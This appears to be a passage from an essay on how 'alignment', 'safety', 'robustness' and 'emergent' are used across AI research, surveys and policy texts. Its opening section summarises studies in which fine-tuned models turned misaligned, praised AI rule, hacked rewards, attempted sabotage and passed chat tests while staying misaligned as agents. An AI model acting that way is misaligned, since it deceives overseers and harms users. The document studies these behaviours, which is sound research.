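"Emergent" here means that the behaviour was not trained for, not that it appears suddenly as models get larger. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the behaviour in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. The behaviour also appeared abruptly partway through fine-tuning, so "emergent" could also apply in the sense of sudden appearance. A version of the original study of emergent misalignment, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

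The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes what sort of character the model plays. A model that learns to predict text learns to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones, and a helper who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) supports this explanation. It identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely realigned the model.

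In these experiments, several kinds of alignment got worse together. The models became less reliable at one task, and their answers became hostile to human values and favourable to AI rule. This may support researchers who think that present-day failures are evidence about takeover, although saying that AI should enslave people is very different from trying to do it.

A fix for misalignment doesn't always spread as widely as the misalignment did. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to exploit flaws in scoring, then trained it on real coding tasks where such exploits worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Telling it during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented this, much as the security-class explanation did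 in Betley and colleagues' experiment. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts was less successful. Afterward the model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked.

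## Citations, co-authorship and peer review in the publication record

Resistance to noise may not bring resistance to attack, so researchers have a reason to read the literature on both. Critics say that shared words lead researchers to overlook work that uses their word in another sense, or to review it by the wrong standard. Publication records offer limited evidence on both complaints.

### Who writes papers with whom

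Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far research on AI safety has separated from research on AI ethics (fairness, accountability, transparency and similar social questions). They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Four cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems.

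Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", "AI robustness" and "emergent capabilities", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "hate speech". Nearly 12,000 papers matched at least one. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442. They scored each remaining paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. On this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics and 609 were mixed.

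They then linked each pair of authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% join two people in the same group. This percentage is the network's *homophily*, and it would be roughly 50% if authors chose their co-authors without regard to group.

Part of the 83.1% comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. They based each author's label on the keywords in all her papers, including joint ones. A purely safety author has no papers that matched an ethics keyword, so she cannot have written one with a purely ethics author. Every link between the groups must therefore involve at least one mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted mixed authors, but their percentages add up exactly if everyone in the count belongs to one of two groups, so they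 presumably assigned each mixed author to the nearer group.

A small example shows how this can inflate the figure. Suppose two co-authors have three papers each, one written together and two written with other people. Each paper is about safety or ethics with equal probability, and an author's label is the topic of most of her papers. If the joint paper is about safety, each author counts as a safety author unless both of her other papers are about ethics, which has a probability of 1/4. The two then get the same label with probability

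$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 62.5\%$$

although neither of them prefers to work with her own side. Roytburg and Miller did compare their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, and it was far above what those networks gave. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so this test can't detect the problem.

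Their second network avoids this problem. Its nodes are papers, linked when they share an author, and each paper's label depends only on its own words. Its homophily is 71.2%, compared with about 50% expected by chance, as before. I think this is the better number. It suggests that people who write about one field usually stay in it, but not that the two fields hardly mix.

The claim that a few people connect the two fields also looks weaker next to its baseline. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and found that 88.1% of these chains pass through the 5% of authors with the most links. (The abstract of their paper attributes the figure to 5% of *papers*.) When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, 86.4% of the chains pass through the same 5%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific people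 connect nearly everyone in a co-authorship network, regardless of field.

The distances between authors are similar. Five or fewer links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly farther from each other than from safety researchers.

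### From co-authors to citations

Even if the 83.1% is accurate, it is weak evidence about mainstream machine learning. The filter removed any paper whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, so a study of blurred photographs or of word links in translation would normally not be in the network. The network therefore can't show whether the people who write such papers ignore AI safety researchers or whether safety researchers ignore them. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the AI safety community's discussion takes place. The safety researchers it includes publish at large conferences, and they are probably better connected to everyone else than those who don't.

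The keywords are also rough. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted by hand, the keywords caught 90.7% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They remark that researchers seem to use the ethics terms in more ways than the surveys that supplied the keywords do. This is why they added the language model, which agreed with one human annotator on 109 of 120 decisions and with another on 113. They used the model only to choose which papers to keep, so the labels behind the homophily figures come from the keyword counts.

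The discarded papers are a poor measure of ambiguity, although each contained a safety or ethics term and was about something else. The language model kept 98% of the matches from ICLR but only 53% of those from NeurIPS, and the two conferences publish much the same kind of work. Differences in vocabulary can hardly explain such a gap, so the procedure probably caused part of it.

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship, not citations, so their results do not directly test the complaint about missed citations. They chose co-authorship because it shows direct collaboration, while a citation is a noisy signal that may mean anything from deep influence to politeness. They say their results measure social and institutional separation and may not reflect a lack of intellectual exchange. Two groups can cite each other often without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller also think the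 barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, an explanation that does not blame vocabulary.

In their ICML paper on the meanings of "AI alignment", Jha and colleagues nevertheless describe the study as an investigation of "citation patterns" that found "citation homophily", and use it to support a proposal for separate reviewer pools. "Homophily" applies to both kinds of network, which may have contributed to the mistake, but careless reading is enough to explain it.

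They also treat the study's "safety" papers as work on takeover avoidance, which is closer to a jingle fallacy. The safety keywords include "jailbreaking", "testing" and "interpretability", and the instructions to the language model include, as an example of a safety paper, a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content. Roytburg and Miller encouraged this misreading by describing safety research in their abstract as centred on deception, very capable systems and existential risk. In Haslanger's terms, their manifest concept of safety was narrower than their operative concept, the reverse of the pattern that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe.

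Testing whether a shared word causes missed citations would require comparing pairs of topics. Suppose papers on corruption robustness contain 4,000 references, and 5% of the literature they could have cited is about adversarial attacks. If they cited in proportion, 200 of the references would be to work on attacks. If the real number is 100, the ratio of observed to expected citations is 0.5. This ratio must be compared with the ratio for a topic that is equally relevant to corruption robustness but has a different name, such as *domain generalisation*, which is about coping with data from new sources. If the second ratio is also 0.5, the shared word probably makes no difference. If it is 1.5, the shared word may be the cause, but so may any other difference between the topics. It would be hard to find a comparison topic that is equally relevant.

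A change in a word's meaning might give a cleaner test. The 2015 paper on batch normalization gave "covariate shift" a looser meaning, so one could check whether papers about the original problem then lost citations relative to papers on similar statistical problems whose names kept their meanings. One could do the same for word alignment after 2022, but would have to separate the effect of the word from the decline of the translation methods that relied on word alignment. Neither Roytburg and Miller nor the literature review discussed next makes such a comparison.

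### What a search for "alignment" returns

A homonym could cause a missed citation most directly by filling a search with irrelevant papers. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) recorded each stage of such a search for papers on *sociotechnical alignment*, by which they mean making AI systems behave in socially desirable ways. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, which held 37,260 papers published from 2022 to August 2025. Of these, 34,135 had an English abstract.

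Dönmez and Falenska looked for seven words or word stems: "align", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforc", "prefer" and "sociotech". "Align" alone appears in 3,344 abstracts, about one in ten, and some of these must only say that their results "align with" other results. Dönmez and Falenska therefore kept only papers that matched at least two of the seven. They dropped "norm" because it produced too many irrelevant matches, presumably from "normal", "normalization" and the mathematical norm (the length of a vector). As a result, the search would have missed a paper about social norms that used none of the other words.

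| Step | Papers left | Papers removed | Did the removed papers use "alignment" in another sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two keywords | 1,089 | 33,046 | Some probably did |
| Remove ten groups of papers on other topics | 790 | 299 | Probably no more than about 102 |
| Three people read the titles and abstracts | 497 | 293 | Some may have |
| Keep work with a social aspect | 291 | 206 | No, these were about technical AI alignment |
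| Keep work on text only | 281 | 10 | No |

The drop from 37,260 papers to 281 looks like a striking measure of how ambiguous "alignment" is, but most of it isn't. The last two steps removed 216 papers that the readers had already judged to be about AI alignment, because the review had a narrower subject. At the second step, a program sorted the papers by topic, and Dönmez and Falenska discarded ten of the resulting groups, among them medical applications, code generation and tutoring. Only two of the ten suggest another sense of "alignment": 69 papers on models that combine pictures and text, and 33 on translation. Even some of those may have been about human feedback, since developers also train translation systems on people's preferences. (The appendix says that this step removed 373 papers, which doesn't fit the totals before and after it.)

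Another sense of the word could account for at most 395 of the 1,089 papers (102 + 293), or 36%. The true share is probably much lower, because a paper could also fail the reading stage by mentioning rewards and preferences in passing.

Of the 1,089 papers, 497 were relevant to AI alignment. The irrelevant ones are a nuisance, but anyone willing to read a few hundred titles can deal with them. The bigger risk is that people who are not writing a literature review will stop at the first page of results.

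The reading stage gave a more direct measure of confusion. Before working separately, the three annotators, all master's students in computational linguistics, used a codebook to label the same 50 abstracts, marking, among other things, whether each paper was about alignment. Their average agreement on that question, measured by kappa, was 0.55. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.80 on another 50 abstracts. Both batches were small, and some of the disagreement was probably over borderline papers rather than the meaning of the word.

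Ambiguity remained in the final 281 papers. The annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a model towards, such as safety, fairness or a particular culture. Their most common label was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 papers whose abstracts didn't make this clear. They also reported that papers used "values", "safety" and "fairness" in substantially different ways. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of influential work on value alignment, similarly criticises researchers for often pursuing it without specifying what they mean by human values.

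The phrase "cross-lingual alignment" is familiar from work on word vectors, but the collection also includes a newer use. "Reuse Your Rewards", a 2024 paper, uses it for adapting a language model to human preferences in one language with a *reward model* (a program that scores answers) trained on another language. A search for the phrase will find both topics.

None of this shows that anyone missed a paper they should have cited. Dönmez and Falenska found relevant papers despite the ambiguity by spending a lot of time reading. They say they may have missed relevant work that uses other terms, but that problem comes from one idea having several names, not from ambiguous terms.

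### How conferences choose reviewers

Large conferences receive thousands of submissions, so they rely largely on software to choose reviewers. *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* (Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. A program compares the text of each submission with each reviewer's past papers and calculates a similarity score. Organisers may then adjust the score using manually selected subject areas and *bids*, in which reviewers look through abstracts and indicate which papers they would like to review. Another program assigns the reviewers, often by maximising the total score. Conferences combine text similarity, subject areas and bids in different ways, and there is little evidence about which combination works best.

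A shared word could mislead any of these steps. If the list of subject areas includes "alignment" with no explanation, an expert on matching captions to pictures and an expert on AI takeover may both choose it. Bids are the best protection, because a reviewer who reads that a paper trains a chatbot to follow instructions will know it isn't about word links. But reviewers don't read thousands of abstracts, and a title such as "Improving alignment in vision-language models" could mislead a reviewer who is skimming.

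The effect on text similarity is easiest to see in a worked example. One common method, *TF-IDF*, counts words but gives less weight to words that appear in many documents. If a word occurs $n$ times in a text, and $d$ of the $N$ documents in the collection contain it, its weight in that text is

$$n \times \ln\frac{N}{d}$$

Suppose a paper about getting chatbots to do what their users want mentions "alignment" three times, and 100 of 1,000 submissions contain the word. The word's weight in this paper is $3 \times \ln 10 \approx 7$. The paper also mentions "preference" twice, and 50 submissions contain that word, so its weight is $2 \times \ln 20 \approx 6$. The table gives invented weights for this paper and for the past work of three possible reviewers.

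| Word | The paper | Translation researcher | Human-feedback researcher | AI-control researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alignment | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| preference | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| reward | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| translation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| bilingual | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| feedback | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| deception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Similarity to the paper** | | **0.42** | **0.63** | **0** |

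To get the similarity, the program multiplies the paper's weight for each word by the reviewer's, adds up the products, and divides the total by the vector length of each column. For the translation researcher this is $49 / (11 \times 10.5) \approx 0.42$.

The human-feedback researcher scores highest, even though she never uses the word "alignment" in this example, so the program makes the right choice. But if she already has all the papers she can take, the program ranks the translation researcher, who shares one word with the paper, above the AI-control researcher, who shares none but would probably understand it much better. This kind of mistake happens only when an unsuitable reviewer shares a word with the paper and the suitable reviewers who are still free describe their work in other words.

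Other methods are less exposed to this problem. Stelmakh and colleagues also tested SPECTER, which represents papers as vectors and learns partly from which papers cite which. Papers on translation rarely cite papers on AI takeover, so this should help to keep the senses of "alignment" apart. But if two communities wrongly ignore each other's work on the same problem, a program that learns from their citations may treat them as unrelated and seldom assign one community's papers to reviewers from the other. Missed citations could then make reviewing worse even when the reviewers are not confused about any word.

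The Association for Computational Linguistics had its own program, trained on 45,309 abstracts downloaded in November 2019, before InstructGPT spread the newer sense of "alignment" through language research. The program would have learned the word mostly from papers on translation and similar topics, and might have grouped an early paper on human feedback with them. This is a guess, since Stelmakh and colleagues did not test the program on particular words.

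### How often the matching goes wrong

To find out how accurate these programs are, Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 researchers to rate their expertise on papers they had recently read, from 1 ("I am not qualified to review this paper") to 5, and collected 477 ratings. Given a researcher and two papers, a program makes an error if it picks the wrong paper as the closer match to her expertise. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The programs were wrong in 12% to 30% of cases when the researcher's expertise on the two papers differed greatly, and in 36% to 43% when she knew both subjects well.

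These rates include every kind of mistake, and the study doesn't show how many came from ambiguous words. The participants were not typical reviewers, since 40% were at Carnegie Mellon University. Stelmakh and colleagues had also encouraged them to include papers that might be tricky for a program. The rates could therefore be higher than those at a real conference.

A word-counting program did better when it had more of each paper's text, which fits the idea that context resolves ambiguity. The researchers combined all the errors into a loss that counts large mistakes more heavily, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is what a program gets by treating all papers alike. The program's loss was 0.33 with titles only and 0.27 with abstracts added. Adding the full text lowered it by a further 0.03. A title that contains "alignment" leaves the topic unclear, but repeated mentions of "bilingual" in the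 full text would narrow it down. However, more text would also help a program if no word had two meanings.

Later tests suggest that matching words still works surprisingly well. *MERIT* (2026) reports accuracy on pairs of papers, where a new method did best at about 78%, compared with 70% for word counting and about 60% for general-purpose language models without special training for the task. *RATE* (2026) concludes that "precise term matching remains a dominant factor" in assigning reviewers. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (2026) compares ways of finding the designated reviewer for each of a set of proposals, and reports that word counting ranked that person highest most consistently.

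Word counting doesn't do badly compared with methods that represent meaning, which suggests that homonyms are not a major source of error. Technical papers are full of rare terms with one meaning, and these probably outweigh a few common, ambiguous ones. Still, an average over all of computer science could hide a problem for papers on alignment or robustness. This would be easy to check by collecting the same kind of ratings for, say, 200 papers with "alignment" in the title and seeing whether the error rate is higher than for other papers.

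### Looking for confused reviews

A reviewer poorly matched to a paper does not always write a confused review. A translation researcher assigned a paper on chatbots may notice the mismatch at once, say that the subject is outside her expertise, and give a cautious score. Researchers can find confusion only by reading the reviews, which conferences such as ICLR publish on OpenReview.

It would be hard to decide which reviews count as confusing two meanings of a word. Suppose a paper claims that its image classifier is "robust" and reports tests on fog and blur, and a reviewer objects that it includes no adversarial attacks. If the paper says clearly that it is about natural disturbances, the reviewer is judging it by another meaning of the word. But if the abstract just says "robust", the objection is reasonable, because the paper has claimed more than it shows. The same objection could therefore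 reflect confusion about the word in one review and help correct it in another. A review calling for "larger models" in a paper on emergent misalignment is just as unclear, since the reviewer may have confused the two senses of "emergent" or may want to know whether the result holds at scale.

The authors' reply often helps show whether an objection came from confusion over a word. If they explain that they mean something else by it, and the reviewer agrees and raises the score, the confusion was real but did limited damage. If the reviewer accepts the clarification but keeps the low score, the objection was probably about something else. Cases where the reviewer never replies would be the most harmful, and they are also the hardest to classify.

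A single review that misunderstands one of the four words would prove only that such confusion is possible. Estimating how common it is requires a sample of reviews that were not selected for being confused. Suppose someone reads 300 randomly chosen reviews of papers with one of the four words in the title and finds no confusion. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate there is a $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$ chance of seeing none. A comparison group of papers whose terms are clear would also help, because reviewers misread papers and disagree with each other for many reasons, and a misunderstanding in a review of an "alignment" paper may have another cause.

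Confused reviews probably lead to rejection more often than others do, so a venue that publishes reviews only for accepted papers would make the problem look rarer than it is. Papers that were never submitted because their authors expected reviewers to misunderstand them would leave no record. A change of wording between a preprint and the published version, such as the one Langosco and colleagues made, does not show that a reviewer was confused.

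## Surveys and policy texts as evidence of false agreement

Publication records show who works together, but not what they mean by the words they share. To establish false agreement, we need evidence that two parties accepted the same sentence but would have explained it in incompatible ways. Surveys and policy texts are good evidence that people accepted a sentence, because respondents choose answers and governments sign documents. They are poorer evidence of what people meant, because few researchers ask respondents or signatories how they understood a word.

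### Asking what "emergent" means

At a language technology conference in Copenhagen in November 2023, Anna Rogers polled her audience on emergent properties at the start of her talk and again near the end. In a July 2024 social media post, she wrote that the most common meaning in her polls was a property that the training data do not account for, and that this meaning gets the most headlines and has the least evidence behind it. Rogers (2025) reported on a survey of 220 language-technology researchers and PhD students. Most of them took "emergence" to mean roughly the same as generalisation, and most did not believe in emergence.

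The respondents may not be typical, particularly if many had come to hear a critic of the idea. Still, the polls show that researchers in one field use the word in different ways, since "most" implies that a minority meant something else.

Differing definitions could make an ordinary opinion poll useless. Suppose 100 researchers agree on all the facts: large models can do things that small ones can't, and nobody has shown that they go beyond their training data. Seventy of them use "emergent" for going beyond the data, and 30 use it for abilities that only large models have. If a pollster asks whether language models have emergent properties, 30% will say yes. In a group with the proportions reversed, 70% would say yes. The polls would seem to show a large difference of opinion between two groups that believe the same things.

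Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers from several fields which criteria matter for "intelligence". The most popular answers were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. They also asked which of several entities are intelligent, and the number who chose current language models fell between the numbers for amoebas and ants. The survey therefore captures both of Haslanger's concepts, what people say a word means and how they apply it. Asking the same two questions about "safety" would test Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim that researchers give a broad definition but apply a narrow one.

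### Agreement about "catastrophic risks"

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, about 10% of those contacted. Its best-known result is that 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, but he did not define "catastrophic risks" in the statement.

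The answers to two other statements suggest that respondents understood the phrase in different ways. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
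| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |

Since 77% agreed with the statement in the first row and 42% with the one in the last, at least 19% agreed with both, assuming the same people answered. These respondents think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but that AGI isn't worth worrying about. Unless they answered carelessly, they must have been thinking mainly of catastrophes with other causes, such as the use of weaker AI in weapons. The safety researchers strongly rejected the statement about AGI, so at least part of their concern was probably about AGI.

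The statement that such risks are overstated is less revealing. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both it and the statement in the first row, but the two views are compatible. For example, a doctor can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of a new flu strain and still want hospitals to watch for it.

Field also asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that the most pressing risk was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought people wrongly expected harm from rogue AI instead of slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Others wrote about machines with wills of their own. These answers show that people read the phrase differently, but Field published only some of them and did not link them to the ratings, so we can't tell whether these people were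 among the 77%.

This is the best survey evidence of false agreement, but it is not proof, and the sample is small. Every average Field gives for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, so the survey probably included only seven of them.

### Recognising a term and knowing its meaning

Field also asked how familiar people were with four AI safety terms, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

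| Term | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on) | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

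Field's survey questions, as he quotes them, contain only the names of the concepts. His definitions are in an appendix, where he defines alignment as the challenge of making AI systems "reliably pursue human values and interests". A researcher who trains chatbots to follow instructions and one who studies AI takeover could both truthfully claim to know the alignment problem well.

"Alignment" is the only one of the four terms that is also common in mainstream machine learning, so some of the 47% may have had a different meaning in mind. But it is also the best known of the four, so we can't work out how many from the figures. A follow-up question asking for a one-sentence definition would have shown how many did.

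In his abstract, Field says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had more than heard of it, since only 63% chose the two lowest options. His argument that sceptics are often just unfamiliar with the literature depends on such measures of familiarity. Familiarity with a term is also a poor guide to familiarity with the idea, since 51% of his respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means.

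### Questions that come with a definition

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, gave more context in its surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The response rate was 15%.

The survey defined "AI safety research" as research aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples were making models easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification) and policy research. About 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more.

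Some respondents saw an extra example, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. This made no detectable difference to the answers (p = 0.564, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large). Respondents may already have thought of bias as a safety problem, or one more example in a list may not matter much. Comparing a version that mentioned only bias with one that mentioned only existential risk would have been more informative.

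The survey's definition makes "safety" a general word, so the 70% of respondents did agree that someone should do more research of this broad kind. But some of them may have wanted more work on bias and others more work on extinction, and the result doesn't show that 70% support either. Anyone who quotes it as support for work on preventing extinction creates a false agreement.

Grace and colleagues also described the alignment problem instead of relying on its name. They summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked whether it points at an important problem. Of those asked, 41% called the problem very important and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, though not generally more valuable to work on today. Respondents who use "alignment" differently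 were at least responding to the same text, so the result is more reliable than Field's 47% as evidence about one particular problem.

### When a definition is not enough

Survey respondents may not use the definition they are given. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the dates should be close, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

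The researchers don't know why. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". The gap persisted in the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the dates as 2042 and 2098.

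The questions about extinction had a similar problem. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group estimated the probability that people's *inability to control* advanced AI will cause the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the second group gave a higher average (19.4% against 16.2%) and a higher median (10% against 5%). Mentioning loss of control probably made a particular scenario easier to imagine.

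People often describe these figures as the chance of extinction, but Portfolio points out that the question also covers permanent disempowerment. Two respondents could both answer 10% even if one has in mind humans surviving under machine rule and the other has in mind everyone dying.

### Robustness and alignment in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its robustness requirement covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Its cybersecurity requirement covers attacks, including *data poisoning* (tampering with the training data) and adversarial examples.

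In 2025, Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck compared the terms in Article 15 of the EU AI Act with those used in machine learning. They matched the Act's "robustness" to what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and its "cybersecurity" to adversarial robustness.

The Act is also not quite consistent. In its recitals, which explain the law but do not create obligations, "technical robustness and safety" includes resilience against attempts by outsiders to misuse a system.

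The texts therefore show that the legal and technical meanings differ. But false agreement would also require, for example, a regulator and a developer who both accept that a product is "robust" while one is thinking of sensor faults and the other of attacks. This would probably do little damage for high-risk systems, because the same article requires protection against both. It would matter more if a company relied on the word alone when buying a system.

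Article 15 also leaves open whether developers should measure the average or the worst case. It calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. The people who develop those benchmarks and methods will have to decide which errors a robust system may make and how often.

A recital on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. It doesn't specify whose intent, and a developer, a user and a government may want different things. Someone who knows "alignment" from InstructGPT might read this as a demand that models follow instructions.

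That reading is less likely because the same recital mentions models that copy themselves. The Commission's 2025 code of practice for developers of these models also lists misalignment with human intent or values as a possible source of loss of control. So false agreement between a developer and a regulator is possible, but neither text shows that it has happened.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

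The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. The German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* also cover both. Speakers normally tell the two meanings apart from context, and *anquan* may be a general word for freedom from danger, whether accidental or deliberate, rather than an ambiguous one.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The Chinese version translates "safe" as *anquan* and "secure" as *kekao*, which means "reliable", presumably because *anquan* also means "secure" and using it twice would have sounded odd. The two official versions therefore differ, because a system that never breaks down but is easy to hack could be reliable without being secure. This does not prove that the diplomats misunderstood each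 other, since most of them could read the English version.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, also from 2024 and published by a cybersecurity standards committee, uses "safety" to cover stolen data, biased algorithms, attacks on models and the possibility that AI might one day seize control from people. American officials might overestimate how much of the framework is about that last concern if they know "AI safety" as a name for it, or miss that part altogether if they translate the Chinese term *anquan* as "security".

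American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American account described an exchange about AI risk and safety, in which the United States raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account included a complaint about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments clearly had different priorities, but each probably understood the other's complaints, and the difference in priorities is not evidence that a word misled anyone.

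The ambiguity mostly disappears when the parties spell out what they mean. Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing in March 2024 and named specific "red lines" for AI. These ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceive their developers. The signatories accepted the same list, whether they think of the subject as *anquan* or "safety".

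### Reports and institutes with "safety" in their titles

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, focuses on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI. It groups them into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright.

National institutes and programmes define the scope of AI safety differently. When the British government renamed its institute in 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute's mandate that year emphasised cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In India, the government's programme for "safe and trusted" AI has funded projects on reducing bias and protecting privacy.

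An official from each country could endorse "international cooperation on AI safety" while having a different list in mind of what "safety" covers. That makes false agreement possible, but the governments publish their lists, so negotiators can check what the others mean. Members of the public who see only the word "safety" are more likely to be misled.

### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

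In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported on what it called emergent properties. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the programme's claim that "some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", and comments that no scientific definition of emergence has ever included systems teaching themselves. The programme's example was a Google model that had supposedly adapted on its own to Bengali, a language it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said on the programme that the model could translate all of Bengali after very little prompting in the language.

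Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that the training data for Google's PaLM model included Bengali. Google's own documentation listed it as a tiny share of the total. But PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, and even 0.01% of that is 78 million tokens, or about the length of hundreds of novels.

A Google spokesperson then told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate or to answer questions. So the parties were using different senses of emergence:

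- The programme meant that the model had acquired a language missing from its training.
- Mitchell addressed that claim and refuted it.
- Google's spokesperson meant that the model had acquired a skill that was not its training objective.

None of them relied on the sense in which an ability appears only in larger models, because nobody compared PaLM with a smaller one.

Of the cases here, the Bengali example comes closest to passing the test for false agreement. Google and the programme's makers both presented it as emergence, but Google later explained what it meant in a way that contradicted the broadcast. Still, the journalists may have misunderstood a technical explanation, or the executives may have spoken more loosely than the spokesperson did.

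The dispute between Google and Mitchell was closer to a false *disagreement*, since both accepted that the training data included Bengali. They still differed over whether it is remarkable that a model trained on such data can translate the language. That depends partly on whether the data also contained translations between Bengali and English, which neither side's statement settles.

CSET reports that the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives described the 2022 paper on emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The Committee was referring to a re-analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, who had claimed only that some of the sudden jumps in performance came from the choice of score. Both groups could have agreed that "emergent abilities are a mirage", but the Committee would have meant something much stronger. CSET adds that researchers found scores that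 rise more smoothly only after they had seen the jumps, so it remains unclear whether anyone could have used those scores to predict a jump.

### When vagueness helps

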